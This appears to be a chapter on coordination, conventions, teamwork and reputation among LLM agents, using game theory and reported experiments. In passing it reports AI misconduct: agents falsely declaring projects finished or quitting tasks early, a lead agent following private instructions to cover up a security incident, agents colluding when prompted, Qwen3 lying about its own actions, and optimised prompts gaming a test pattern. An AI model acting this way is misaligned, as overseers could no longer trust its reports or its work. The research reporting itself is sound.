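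With three of the four models tested, every population agreed on a name within about 15 rounds, where a round gives each agent roughly one turn. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents and populations choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement. Once a population had settled on a name, it kept using that name.

The researchers told agents to maximise their own accumulated points, so the setup didn't make them myopic. But foresight was of little use to an agent that didn't know it would meet the same partners again. A simple mathematical model, in which agents only remember names and repeat the ones that worked, produced almost the same curve of rising success. This is decent evidence that the agents needed only memory and an incentive to match.

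The agents didn't choose evenly among the names, though. In one test the names were Q and M, and a single agent with no memory chose M 51% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. After two interactions, agents chose M 56% of the time. The bias came from how agents read their histories. An agent that had failed first with Q and then with M chose M 55% of the time, while an agent that had failed first with M and then with Q chose Q only 15% of the time. Small differences like this build up as agents interact, until the population heavily favours one name. A developer who tested only single agents with empty memories would have missed this bias.

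Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn settled conventions by adding agents that always used the other name. The share of these agents needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the population had started with. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured name without any such agents. In similar experiments with people, about 25% was enough. Conventions among models can therefore be very sturdy or very fragile, and anyone relying on one would have to test that particular model and convention.

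### When the better choice is riskier

In the naming game, agreeing on any name gives the same payoff. The stag hunt, which described honest trade between patient agents in the previous section, can also be played just once. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
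| First hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both hunt stag, each gets 4 and would get 3 by switching to hare, so d equals v and the critical discount factor is zero. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, but each then gets only 2.

Let p be the chance that the other hunter goes for the stag. Hunting stag is then worth 4p on average, and hunting hare is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Stag is at least as good if 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3. A hunter who thinks the other is 60% likely to hunt stag should hunt hare, although both would be better off if both hunted stag. Doubt about each other keeps them from doing so, and the discount factor does not appear in the calculation.

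Mistakes make this worse in the long run. In the full version of Young's model, agents occasionally choose at random instead of giving the best reply. Suppose each hunter samples ten past choices. If everyone has been hunting stag, four mistaken choices of hare in the sample are enough to make a hunter switch to hare, but switching back once everyone hunts hare takes seven mistaken choices of stag. If each choice has a 1% chance of being a mistake, a given set of ten is more than a million times as likely to contain four mistakes as seven. As *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) recounts, Kandori and colleagues showed in 1993 that such small, persistent shocks can lead a population to the risk-dominant equilibrium, which here is hunting hare. Agents that only react to the past will therefore tend to end up hunting hare, even if they start by hunting stag, which is better for everyone.

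Talking beforehand can remove the doubt. If the first hunter says "stag" and the second believes it, the second does best by hunting stag, which makes stag the best choice for the first too. Neither hunter has to keep a promise against their own interest.

The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out a weakness in this reasoning in 1990. A hunter who intends to hunt hare still prefers the other to hunt stag, because the hare hunter then gets 3 instead of 2. That hunter would also say "stag", so a careful listener learns nothing from the word. The problem doesn't arise in the corridor, because a robot that plans to keep left gains only if the other robot believes it. A developer designing a stag hunt could remove the problem by giving the safe option the same payoff whatever the other agent does.

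*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested language models on a four-player stag hunt, with and without a stage for messages, and found that communication enabled cooperation. Larger groups need communication more. With payoffs like those above and a stag that escapes unless all four hunt it, hunting the stag is worthwhile only if a hunter thinks each of the other three is at least about 87% likely to join in, assuming they decide independently.

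If a myopia rule lets an agent count everything up to the end of the current hunt, the agent has a reason to send the message. If the rule makes it ignore everything beyond its present action, it has no reason to, because sending the message is itself an action and the benefit comes only with the next one. The strictest rule could therefore prevent agents from using their easiest way of agreeing, even in a game that needs no patience from one round to the next.

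### When agents prefer different conventions

The two agents that prefer different data formats agree that matching is better than not matching, but disagree about which format to use. Language models have done worse in this kind of game than in either pure matching or the prisoner's dilemma. Akata and colleagues measured the share of the maximum possible payoff that five models from 2022 and 2023 earned. GPT-4, the best overall, earned 99% in games where both players wanted the same outcome, 87% in games of the prisoner's dilemma type, and 80% in the family that includes the format game.

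GPT-4 lowered its own score by failing to take turns with an alternating partner. It matched its partner in only half the rounds and averaged 5 points, when following the pattern would have earned it 8.5. Changing the wording, labels, cover story and payoffs did not get it to alternate.

In another experiment, 195 people played against either ordinary GPT-4 or a version prompted to predict their move before choosing its own. In the coordination game, people facing the prompted version matched its choice more often and scored higher. The prompt made no clear difference to people's scores in the prisoner's dilemma, which makes sense if it improves an agent's reply to its partner without changing the agent's goals.

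Later models have done better, though unevenly. By the end of the repeated format games in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and OpenAI's GPT-4o moderately well, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to match. Letting agents exchange messages may not help. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* found that GPT-4o improved markedly over the rounds when it could not communicate, the reverse of the pattern in the paper's prisoner's dilemma games, where communication consistently helped. One possible reason is that agents with different favourites can each use their messages to argue for their own, which brings them no closer to agreeing.

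The evidence for newer models is less direct. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The games included the format game with the payoffs used here and the stag hunt in the table above. The models matched their partners' choices in 62% to 85% of rounds. But that figure pools six games, including matching pennies, where one player wins by failing to match, so a model could be weak at the format game without this being visible in the total. The most advanced models also played only against fixed programs, once per program.

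Aharon and colleagues studied a bargaining game in which two players divide up disks on a board without talking. If they agree on who should have a disk, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, both are penalized. The researchers matched models' choices with choices that students had made in an earlier experiment. The 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-oss was much better than the 20-billion one at avoiding pointless disputes. Using the larger model raised the human side's average payoff from 18.8 to 32.0, while the model's own stayed at about 28.5.

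These results suggest that the weakness Akata and colleagues found was specific to particular models and is fading, but they don't show that it has gone. They also provide no evidence that impatience caused it. Affonso's data suggest that coordination and cooperation in dilemmas are largely separate. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 1.5% of the time in Affonso's cooperation games, most of which are dilemmas, but its coordination was within the same fairly narrow range as every other model's.

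### Moving to a better convention

Patience does matter when a group needs to replace a convention. Suppose a large group of agents exchange orders in an old format, and each gets 1 per round. With a new format each would get 2, but two agents using different formats get 0. An agent that switches first expects three rounds of mismatches before the others follow, and if it doesn't switch, nobody will.

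Staying with the old format is worth 1/(1 − δ). Changing brings nothing for three rounds and 2 in every round after that, which is worth 2δ³/(1 − δ). Changing is at least as good if 2δ³ ≥ 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.79. Honest trade in parts needed a δ of only 0.5, so agents with a δ of 0.6 could sustain it and still do better to keep using the old, bad format.

More generally, if a mismatch gives a payoff of 0, the threshold is (old payoff / new payoff)^(1/n), where n is the number of mismatched rounds.

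| Mismatched rounds | New format pays 1.2 | New format pays 2 | New format pays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Small improvements that spread slowly require nearly perfect patience. Switching to stags in the stag hunt also takes patience if a group has settled on hares and its members can't talk. A hunter who goes after stags alone gives up 2 per round in the hope of earning 4 per round later, so if the first three hunts fail, the threshold discount factor is again 0.79.

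These figures assume that the others are sure to follow. If there is only a 50% chance that they will, and the mover otherwise returns to the old format after three rounds, the threshold for the original case rises to 0.87. Patience makes a change possible but does not guarantee it, because patient agents may each wait for someone else to go first. An agent that waits keeps earning about 1 per round during the change and gets the full benefit afterwards.

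A myopic agent will never be the first to switch to the new format, but it will switch once enough others have. If a share p of its possible partners use the new format, switching is worth 2p today and staying is worth 1 − p, so it switches once p reaches one third. Mistakes could eventually bring the group to that point. In Young's model they even favour the new format here, since with samples of ten it takes four mistakes to leave the old format and seven to leave the new one. But if each choice has a 1% chance of being a mistake, only about two in every million sets of ten choices would contain four mistakes.

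People can speed up the switch. An operator could fix a third of the agents on the new format and let the rest adapt, although Ashery and colleagues found that the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, so the right share for a real model has to come from testing. The operator could instead pay each early mover slightly more than 1 for every mismatched round, as long as the payment arrives in that round, because a myopic agent would ignore one due next month. Everyone could also change at once, as drivers in Sweden did when traffic moved from the left side of the road to the right early one morning in September 1967. Once drivers expected the others to change at that hour, each had an immediate reason to do the same.

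All three methods need someone who cares about later rounds, even if the agents don't. A company that runs every agent in its warehouse can update them overnight, so a myopia rule would do it little harm here. In an open market where the agents belong to hundreds of firms, there may be nobody with the authority to set a date or the money to pay the first movers. Each agent would then earn 1 per round instead of 2 for as long as the old format lasted.

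## Teamwork with a shared goal, and where it still needs foresight

Suppose one company owned all the agents stuck with the old data format, and every agent counted the company's total earnings as its own payoff. It would then not matter which agent bore the cost of switching first. But the cost would still come before the gain, so an agent with a δ of 0 would still not switch.

In a common-payoff team, every member receives the same payoff from the joint result. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of such teams in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They left out conflicts of interest and asked how members with different information should share it and divide up the decisions.

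### Why the best plan needs no punishment

When a team follows the plan that gives it the highest payoff, no member can gain by departing from it alone. The departure would produce another plan that the team could have chosen, so the team's payoff can't be higher, and each member receives the team's payoff. This makes d equal to v for every member, and the critical discount factor is zero.

The argument also works when members know different things. A plan then specifies what each member does given what it has seen, and the payoff is an average over the situations the team might face.

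Suppose a help desk has a triage agent and a repair agent. The triage agent reads each ticket, and the repair agent must load either billing tools or network tools before it starts. Half of the tickets need each. The team gets 10 points for a solved ticket and nothing if the repair agent loads the wrong tools. If the repair agent guesses, the team averages 5 points per ticket. If the triage agent sends a message saying which tools to load, and each message takes 2 points off the team's score, the team gets 8. The message is worth sending as long as the deduction is less than 5 points. Aumann's worry about the stag hunter's promise doesn't arise, because a false message would lower the sender's own score.

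The best plan is always an equilibrium, but the team can settle on a worse equilibrium instead. If the repair agent ignores messages and always loads billing tools, the triage agent does best to send none. If no messages arrive, the repair agent loses nothing by ignoring them. Neither agent can improve on 5 by changing alone, although a developer who writes the instructions for both could easily fix the problem.

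### Deterrence and investment

In the trade in parts, patience matters because it lets the threat of retaliation deter cheating. Agents who fully share a payoff don't need deterrence, but patience also lets them invest. An agent invests when it accepts a loss now because its action will itself produce a larger payoff later. For example, someone alone on an island invests by planting grain instead of eating it, even though nobody is there to reward or punish them.

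One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that nobody could find out who did what. Honest trade would collapse, because a cheat would no longer risk losing the customer, but a team with the shared goal of growing grain would still grow it.

### The handover

Suppose an agent finishes one step of a software project and a different agent will take over the next. If the first agent writes documentation, the team loses 1 now and gains 3 at the next step. Both agents count the team's payoff in full, so writing the documentation is worth 3δ − 1 to the first agent.

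| δ | Value of writing the documentation |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 |

An agent with a δ of 0 refuses, although its goal is fully shared. It agrees once δ is at least one third.

The proof about teams holds here only for agents that share the payoff of the whole project. An agent with a δ of 0 counts only the payoff of the present step, so two such agents working at different steps in effect have different goals.

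An investment that gives up c now to gain b after n steps is worth making when δ is at least (c/b)^(1/n). If writing documentation gives up 1 now to gain 3 after three steps, δ must be at least 0.69. If the gain arrives after ten steps, δ must be at least 0.90. If the gain is spread evenly, with 1 at each of the next three steps, δ only needs to be at least 0.54.

Investment can continue under several conditions that make deterrence fail. Knowing which order would be the last removed the reason to trade honestly on every order, including the first. In a twelve-step project, nobody documents the twelfth step, but documenting the eleventh is still worthwhile because it helps with the twelfth whatever happens afterwards. Agents also have a reason to document their work when they get a new partner every time, since documentation is as useful to a stranger as to an old colleague. Even an agent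 whose operator is about to switch it off has a reason to write documentation, provided it counts what the team earns later.

Real agents do fail at handovers. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so agents work on long projects in separate sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of a post by the AI developer Anthropic, describes agents that tried to do too much in one session, ran out of context halfway through and left behind broken, undocumented code. Agents in later sessions sometimes saw that some work had been done and wrongly declared the project finished.

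Developers responded by building the handover into the software around the model. AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, describes a version in which the system first creates a list of features, a progress file, a code repository and a start-up script from the request. Every later session begins by reading the progress file.

These failures don't show that the agents were impatient, since an agent that has run out of context can't write anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked more like an impatient worker, because it finished tasks early as it neared its context limit. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the developers dealt with this by adding context resets, which didn't change how much the model valued later results. But a progress file could also help with a truly myopic agent. If updating the file is part of the present task and an overseer rewards it immediately with approval,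 the agent needs little foresight of its own.

### When the goals are only almost the same

Everything so far assumes that the members' payoffs are identical. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example of two agents that want almost the same thing and still end up with a terrible result.

Two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its overall quality is the lower of the two numbers. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus any bonus. The agent that chose the lower number gets a bonus of 4, and if the numbers are equal, each gets 2. Here are some of the payoffs.

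| | Second chooses 7 | Second chooses 6 | Second chooses 5 | Second chooses 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chooses 7 | 9, 9 | 6, 10 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| First chooses 6 | 10, 6 | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| First chooses 5 | 9, 5 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 0, 4 |
| First chooses 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both choose 7, each gets 9, but either could get 10 by dropping to 6. If both choose 6, each gets 8 and could get 9 by dropping to 5. The same incentive to drop by one exists at every level until both choose 0, the only equilibrium, where each gets 2 and neither can gain by changing. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms would also end up there if they were based only on the learner's own payoff.

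If v is 9, d is 10 and p is 2, the critical discount factor is (10 − 9)/(10 − 2), or 1/8. It is low because an agent gains only 1 by undercutting and then loses 7 in every later round. Agents with a δ of 0.2 could therefore keep this service at full quality, even though they couldn't sustain honest trade in parts or write the documentation. The quality would still fall to nothing if their δ were 0.

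Conitzer's slides, *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, use a larger version with qualities from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Each player gets 111 if both choose full quality, a player who undercuts gets 112, and the only equilibrium gives each player 11. The critical discount factor is therefore 1/101, so almost any patience is enough.

How closely the goals must match depends on e, the extra that goes to the lower agent, and s, the smallest amount by which an agent can lower its quality. An agent that drops one step from equal quality loses s but raises its extra from e/2 to e, so it gains by undercutting only if s is less than e/2. If e were 1 instead of 4 in the first game, an agent that dropped from 7 to 6 would get 7 instead of 7.5, so full quality would be a one-shot equilibrium. But if agents can lower quality by as little as they like, any extra gives them a reason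 to undercut.

To find out whether agents really form a team, a developer should therefore look at what each agent's own choice adds to its own score. Speed bonuses and individual token budgets (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes) can both act like the extra 4. The developer should then check whether an agent could take a shortcut that does so little damage that the bonus outweighs the agent's share of it.

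### Effort that nobody can see

Team members may also be tempted to leave the work to others when nobody can see who did it. In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem, which is called moral hazard in teams. Suppose an effort costs a member c and raises the team's output by Y, of which the member receives a share α. The team gains if Y is greater than c, but the member gains only if αY is greater than c. In a team of two that splits its output equally, an effort that costs 3 and produces 5 is worth making for the team but not for the member, who receives only 2.5.

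Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned this into a game for AI agents. Each agent has a case to decide, and one of the options is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which one, and to do so it must pay a query cost k and give up the chance to earn 0.35 on its own task. It can then post an anonymous warning. An agent earns 0.15 for making the right final choice, and each agent earns another 0.50 if everyone chooses correctly.

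The table gives one agent's payoff in a team of two, assuming that helpers always post a correct warning and that an agent without a warning picks the option that looks best. In the standard version, that option is the unsafe one.

| | Partner helps | Partner does its own task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 0.65 − k | −k |
| Agent does its own task | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Mutual help is a one-shot equilibrium if k is at most 0.15, and it is better for both agents than mutual neglect if k is below 0.30. Between those values the game is a dilemma. If the agents play it repeatedly and can tell when help has stopped, the critical discount factor is (k − 0.15)/0.15, which is 1/3 when k is 0.20 and 2/3 when k is 0.25.

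At Malenfant's standard cost of 0.10, mutual help needs no patience between games, but helping is worthwhile only if the agent thinks its partner is at least 90% likely to help too. Mutual help also needs foresight within the game, because the query comes two stages before the final choice. An agent that discounted each stage and received the reward for its own task at once would need a δ of about 0.95 per stage, even if it were certain of its partner's help.

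Malenfant tested 14 open-weight models and four leading commercial ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the query 98.9% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70% at 0.30, and only 4.4% at 0.40. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made it 100% of the time when queries were free, 45.6% at 0.30, and 13.3% at 0.40. Agents that maximised only their own payoffs would have had reason to stop querying once the cost rose above 0.15, so both models seem to have been closer to doing what was best for the pair.

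In another experiment, Malenfant paired the model with a scripted partner and varied the model's share of the team reward. At the standard cost, helping raised the model's own payoff only if its share was above 45%. GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own payoff almost exactly across the range of costs, never helping just below the break-even share and always helping just above it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping lowered its own payoff, and Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. Both understood the payoffs perfectly, and in their explanations they sometimes prioritized keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

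But Fable 5 had rarely helped in the first experiment. It made the query only 5.6% of the time at a cost of 0.15, and its teams never succeeded at any cost level. A developer who saw only one experiment would badly misjudge the model's behavior in the other.

Many teams failed for reasons other than shirking. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, made the query in 77.8% of cases, but the information reached the other agent only 9.2% of the time. Teams can also score well while hardly helping each other. When Malenfant used software to rewrite the prompts of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to improve its score, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The rewritten prompts relied on the pattern that the best-looking option was always unsafe. Once Malenfant removed the pattern, success fell to 12.5%.

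### What teams of AI agents gain

Developers already use teams of agents for ordinary work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* describes a lead agent that coordinates research and hands parts of it to subagents. Anthropic found that a lead agent with subagents did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's internal research test (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Much of this gain may come from using more tokens. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's post, reports that the system used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat and that token use explained about 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent given as many tokens might have closed much of the gap. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) notes that teams often do only slightly better than single agents on popular benchmarks.

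Anthropic found teams of agents most useful when the agents could work in parallel on more information than one context window can hold, and a poor fit when all the agents had to share the same context or depended heavily on each other. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* gives the example of a subagent that finds a security flaw affecting another subagent's work. The orchestrator has to notice the connection and pass the information on, and critical details often get lost after several such handoffs.

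None of these difficulties involves a subagent that gains by letting the others down. Foresight still matters because the lead agent uses tokens on instructions now and gets results several steps later. If it gave no weight to later results, it would have no reason to delegate unless something rewarded the delegation itself.

### How they fail

Cemri and colleagues classified the failures of agent teams, using 1,642 records of the teams at work, and called the result MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). The teams used models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the mix of failures may differ in newer teams.

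| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| System design, including poor specification | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents, including lost or ignored information | 32.3% |
| Missing or faulty checks | 23.5% |

"Misalignment" here means that agents misunderstood or ignored each other, not necessarily that they wanted different things. None of the 14 kinds of failure in MAST is a conflict of interest. The nearest is withholding information, at 0.85%, which an agent can easily do unintentionally.

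Some of the missing checks could be shirking, because a skipped check looks the same in a log whether the agent was saving effort or overlooked it. But even if shirking explained every failure in that row and every case of withholding, about three quarters of the failures would have other causes. Most of the systems in the study were built by one developer for one purpose, so these figures are weak evidence about agents that work for different owners.

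The way a developer arranges a team affects how it tends to fail. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied agents that estimated probabilities together. When the agents criticised each other's answers, pressure to agree led them to abandon a correct minority view. When they worked in sequence, later agents answered confidently without checking that earlier ones had found real evidence.

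Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that did represent different people or organisations. They collected more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in settings that ranged from shared goals to direct competition. Of the 20 kinds of failure they identified, 14 concern finding the right partner, keeping records consistent or checking claims. The other six concern conduct, such as leaking private information or colluding. They didn't measure how often these failures occur, so there is no percentage to compare with the MAST figures.

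Many of the failures looked like those of an ordinary team. Agents could consult a directory of other agents, but whether they contacted anyone depended mostly on whether the task mentioned what the others had. In one legal task, the lead agent said nobody had provided an expert's report, but an agent it had never contacted had it. Lead agents also often filed their work before colleagues had replied, more so in larger teams.

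Conflicting interests did cause some failures. In one security exercise, the lead agent had private instructions to cover up what had happened and reported isolating the wrong computer. An analyst agent noticed and objected, but then entered the wrong computer in its own record. Agents colluded only when the researchers prompted them to, and even then some models consistently refused.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Such a check is an investment too. Suppose it lowers the team's payoff by 1 now and catches an error one time in ten, and an uncaught error lowers the payoff by 30 three steps later. The check prevents an average loss of 3, so an agent that shares the team's goal needs a δ of at least 0.69 to make it. In the runs, claims were checked only where the system required it, for example through an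 automatic comparison that rejected work when two sets of results differed too much. If an agent can't finish its current step until the check has passed, it has a reason to run the check even with a δ of 0, as long as the gain from finishing the step is larger than the loss from checking.

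## Cooperation that depends on future reward or punishment

An agent that shares its team's goal gains nothing when the team fails, though it may skip a useful check because the benefit comes too late. Agents that work for different owners often face dilemmas, in which each gains by defecting against the others. Without a contract or a deposit to rely on, a purely self-interested agent in a dilemma has a reason to cooperate only if defecting today will leave it worse off later.

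### Five arrangements that need patience

Suppose a publisher's agent pays a translation agent 10 in advance to translate a manual, and the translation is worth 15 to the publisher. Doing the work properly costs the translation agent 6 in computing and checking, leaving a profit of 4. If it sends back something worthless, it keeps the whole 10, but the publisher takes its next job elsewhere. Only the side that performs second needs patience here. The publisher can't gain by refusing to pay, since it would then get no translation, so a myopic publisher could trade with a patient translator. It wouldn't pay a myopic translator, because it would expect to lose its 10. Payment on delivery would shift the temptation to the publisher, which could take the translation and keep its money.

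A market for quality works in a similar way, except that the seller usually deals with a different customer each time. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a market to test language models. Its prices could apply to a firm that sells data sets, with a customised data set selling for 3 and a standard one for 1. Cleaning the data costs the seller's agent 1, and buyers find out only afterwards whether it cleaned the data. On a customised order, the agent earns 2 if it does the cleaning and 3 if it doesn't. After a bad review, later customers buy only the standard product, which earns the agent 1 if it skips the cleaning.

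Agents may also need to avoid overusing a shared resource. Suppose four firms' agents search the same public database, and each gets a benefit of 10 per day when all search moderately. An agent that searches heavily gains 3 but slows the database, which reduces every user's benefit by 1, including its own, so it is 2 better off. If all four search heavily, each gets 9.

Restraint isn't always a dilemma. In a game that Affonso classes as a commons dilemma, each player can take up to 50 units from a stock of 100, and everyone gets nothing if they take more than 70 in total. If two players take 35 each, neither has a reason to take more, because the stock would collapse at once. Restraint needs patience when the damage from overuse comes slowly or falls mostly on others.

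Agents that work for strangers can also help each other. Suppose a courier firm's robot finds a lift out of order and could stop to warn another firm's robot heading for it. Stopping would reduce the first robot's earnings by 1 and save the second robot 5. The two will probably never meet again, so the first robot loses by driving on only if other robots hear that it didn't help and stop helping it.

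Finally, rivals can share information. Two banks run fraud-detection agents, and one agent spots a new scam. Warning the rival bank takes almost no effort and would save it 6. But if the scam hurts the rival, some of its customers will move to the first bank, which gains 2. An agent that keeps quiet gets the 2 today but stops receiving warnings once the rival works out what happened. Between firms that don't compete, the same warning would need no patience, because the sender would gain nothing from the other firm's loss.

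| Arrangement | Defector's gain today | Defector's loss in each later round | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid translation | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Clean data sets | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shared database | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Help between strangers | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Warnings between banks | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |

Most of these numbers are invented, so the ranking means little. But a purely self-interested agent with a δ of 0 would do none of the five. The thresholds also assume that everyone who could punish a defector finds out what it did. The publisher knows who cheated it, but the courier robot's future helpers weren't there, so they have to learn about its behaviour from someone else.

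### Reputation among agents that never meet twice

Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of help, called indirect reciprocity, with a donation game in which a donor can give up 1 unit of payoff so that the recipient gains 5. Each run had nine agents, and every pair met exactly once, for a total of 36 meetings. Each agent was the donor in four of its eight meetings. After each meeting, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers call this system ALIGN. They told each agent to care only about its own total payoff, gave it a discount factor, and in most conditions said that the game would continue indefinitely.

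Without messages, only the recipient learns what a donor did, so donating never benefits the donor, however patient it is. With messages, an agent that always donates gives up 1 in one meeting and receives 5 in the next, alternating from then on, so always donating is worth (5δ − 1)/(1 − δ²) to it. This is positive when δ is above 0.2. The value is about −0.5 when δ is 0.1 and 2 when δ is 0.5.

The table shows how often agents donated, averaged separately over the four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models and the four they class as chat models. Each average includes five runs per model.

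| Condition | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, δ of 0.99 | 85% | 87% |
| Messages, δ of 0.5 | 70% | 63% |
| Messages, δ of 0.1 | 14% | 50% |
| Messages, δ of 0.99, known last round | under 1% | 38% |
| No messages, δ of 0.99 | 0% | 11% |

The reasoning models followed the theory closely. They mostly stopped donating when δ fell below the threshold, when the game had a known end, and when nobody else could hear about their behaviour. At a δ of 0.1, they donated 14% of the time overall, and nearly all of those donations came from Kimi-K2-Instruct, which donated 52% of the time. The other three models each donated 4% of the time or less.

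DeepSeek-V3.1 gives the cleanest comparison because the researchers ran it both with and without its thinking mode. Without thinking, it donated 27% of the time at a δ of 0.1, 90% at 0.5 and 94% at 0.99. With thinking, it donated 0%, 80% and 100% of the time. In one explanation at a δ of 0.5, the thinking version correctly put the value of cooperating at about 2.

The chat models responded differently to the discount factor (δ). GPT-4o Mini donated at least 99% of the time at all three values, so the future seems not to have influenced it. LLaMA 4 Maverick donated 24% of the time at a δ of 0.1, 1% at 0.5 and 94% at 0.99, which fits no obvious rule.

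The market had six sellers and six buyers, who again never met the same partner twice. Public reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 35% to 87% among the reasoning models and from 4% to 50% among the chat models. The share of orders for the expensive customised product also rose, from 13% to 67% with the reasoning models and from about 10% to 25% with the chat models.

Self-interest alone doesn't explain one result. Sellers run by OpenAI's o4-mini chose high quality 82% of the time even without reviews, when doing so could bring them no future benefit. They earned 0.72 per round on average, less than the 1 they would have earned by selling cheap standard goods.

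Another test used an exchange in which one side performs first. An investor sends money to a responder, the amount triples on the way, and the responder decides how much to send back. If investors cut off anyone who keeps everything, a responder that normally returns half needs a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.5 to keep doing so, and one that returns a third needs at least 0.33. Investors lose money if they get back less than a third, so this trade can't last when δ is below 0.33.

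Without messages, none of the reasoning models invested more than about 1% of what they had. With messages, DeepSeek's thinking version invested 70% and o4-mini 32%, but Kimi still invested nothing. Reputation therefore helped less reliably here than in the donation game, even though the discount factor was 0.99.

### What a reputation system needs besides patience

Agents have to agree on what a report means. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages with a 0 or 1 and didn't say what the digits stood for, o4-mini's donation rate fell from 98% to 20%. When all the agents knew that 1 meant approval, its donation rate was 99%. Patience was the same in both versions, but the version with unexplained digits lacked a convention, which agents can follow without patience.

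Reputation also depends on people writing reports. In the donation game, sending an honest message takes no effort and lying would bring the recipient no benefit, so honesty is easy to sustain. If writing a review took some effort, a self-interested customer would have no reason to write one unless others later rewarded reviewers, and that reward would motivate only customers with some patience. A myopia rule could therefore damage a market by removing both the sellers' fear of bad reviews and the customers' reason to write reviews.

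Lying is harder to control when agents can report on themselves. When donors could post their own accounts alongside the recipients' messages, Qwen3-235B-Instruct's donations fell from 69% to 0%, and it described its own actions truthfully only 36% of the time. In one case it reasoned that nobody had a track record yet, so readers might not know whom to believe. DeepSeek's thinking version and o4-mini still donated at least 94% of the time and almost always reported truthfully.

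Reputations held up fairly well against deliberate attack. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of the other agents. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the public messages with their own experience and stopped helping agents that kept defecting.

These results are weaker evidence about agents that developers have trained to be myopic, because the agents in these experiments read a discount factor in their instructions and worked out what an agent with that discount factor should do. A model trained to ignore the future might keep or lose the habits that such a calculation overrides. The researchers also gave the models hints about how to find an equilibrium. They concluded that the hints mattered little, but in a prisoner's dilemma version of the game, Kimi's cooperation fell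 from 70% to 14% without the hints.

### People and blue jays

Experiments with people usually vary the chance that participants will play another round with the same partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey of repeated prisoner's dilemmas found that people cooperate more when the repeated game makes cooperation an equilibrium. This supports the idea that expected future dealings matter, but varying the chance of another round does not change how patient the participants are.

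People also cooperate when a game has no future rounds. According to surveys of experiments that Affonso cites, they cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contribute about 38% of their money in public-goods games. In the last round of a game with a known end, they typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time.

Some people defect even when they have good reason to cooperate for the sake of future rounds. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, δ was high enough to sustain cooperation, and the AI partner was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When people couldn't chat with it, the model played close to tit for tat, cooperating in the first round of at least 98% of games and almost never defecting first. Even so, 40% of the participants were best described as defecting every time. Allowing chat almost eliminated this strategy, though it changed neither the payoffs nor the chance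 of another round.

An experiment with captive blue jays came closer to changing patience itself. In *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002), Stephens, McLinn and Stevens had the birds play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for food. In some treatments a bird could eat its winnings straight away. In others the food from several rounds piled up in view and the bird could eat it only at the end, so taking a larger reward now no longer meant eating sooner. Cooperation stayed high only when the birds had to wait for the food and their partner reciprocated, and declined otherwise.

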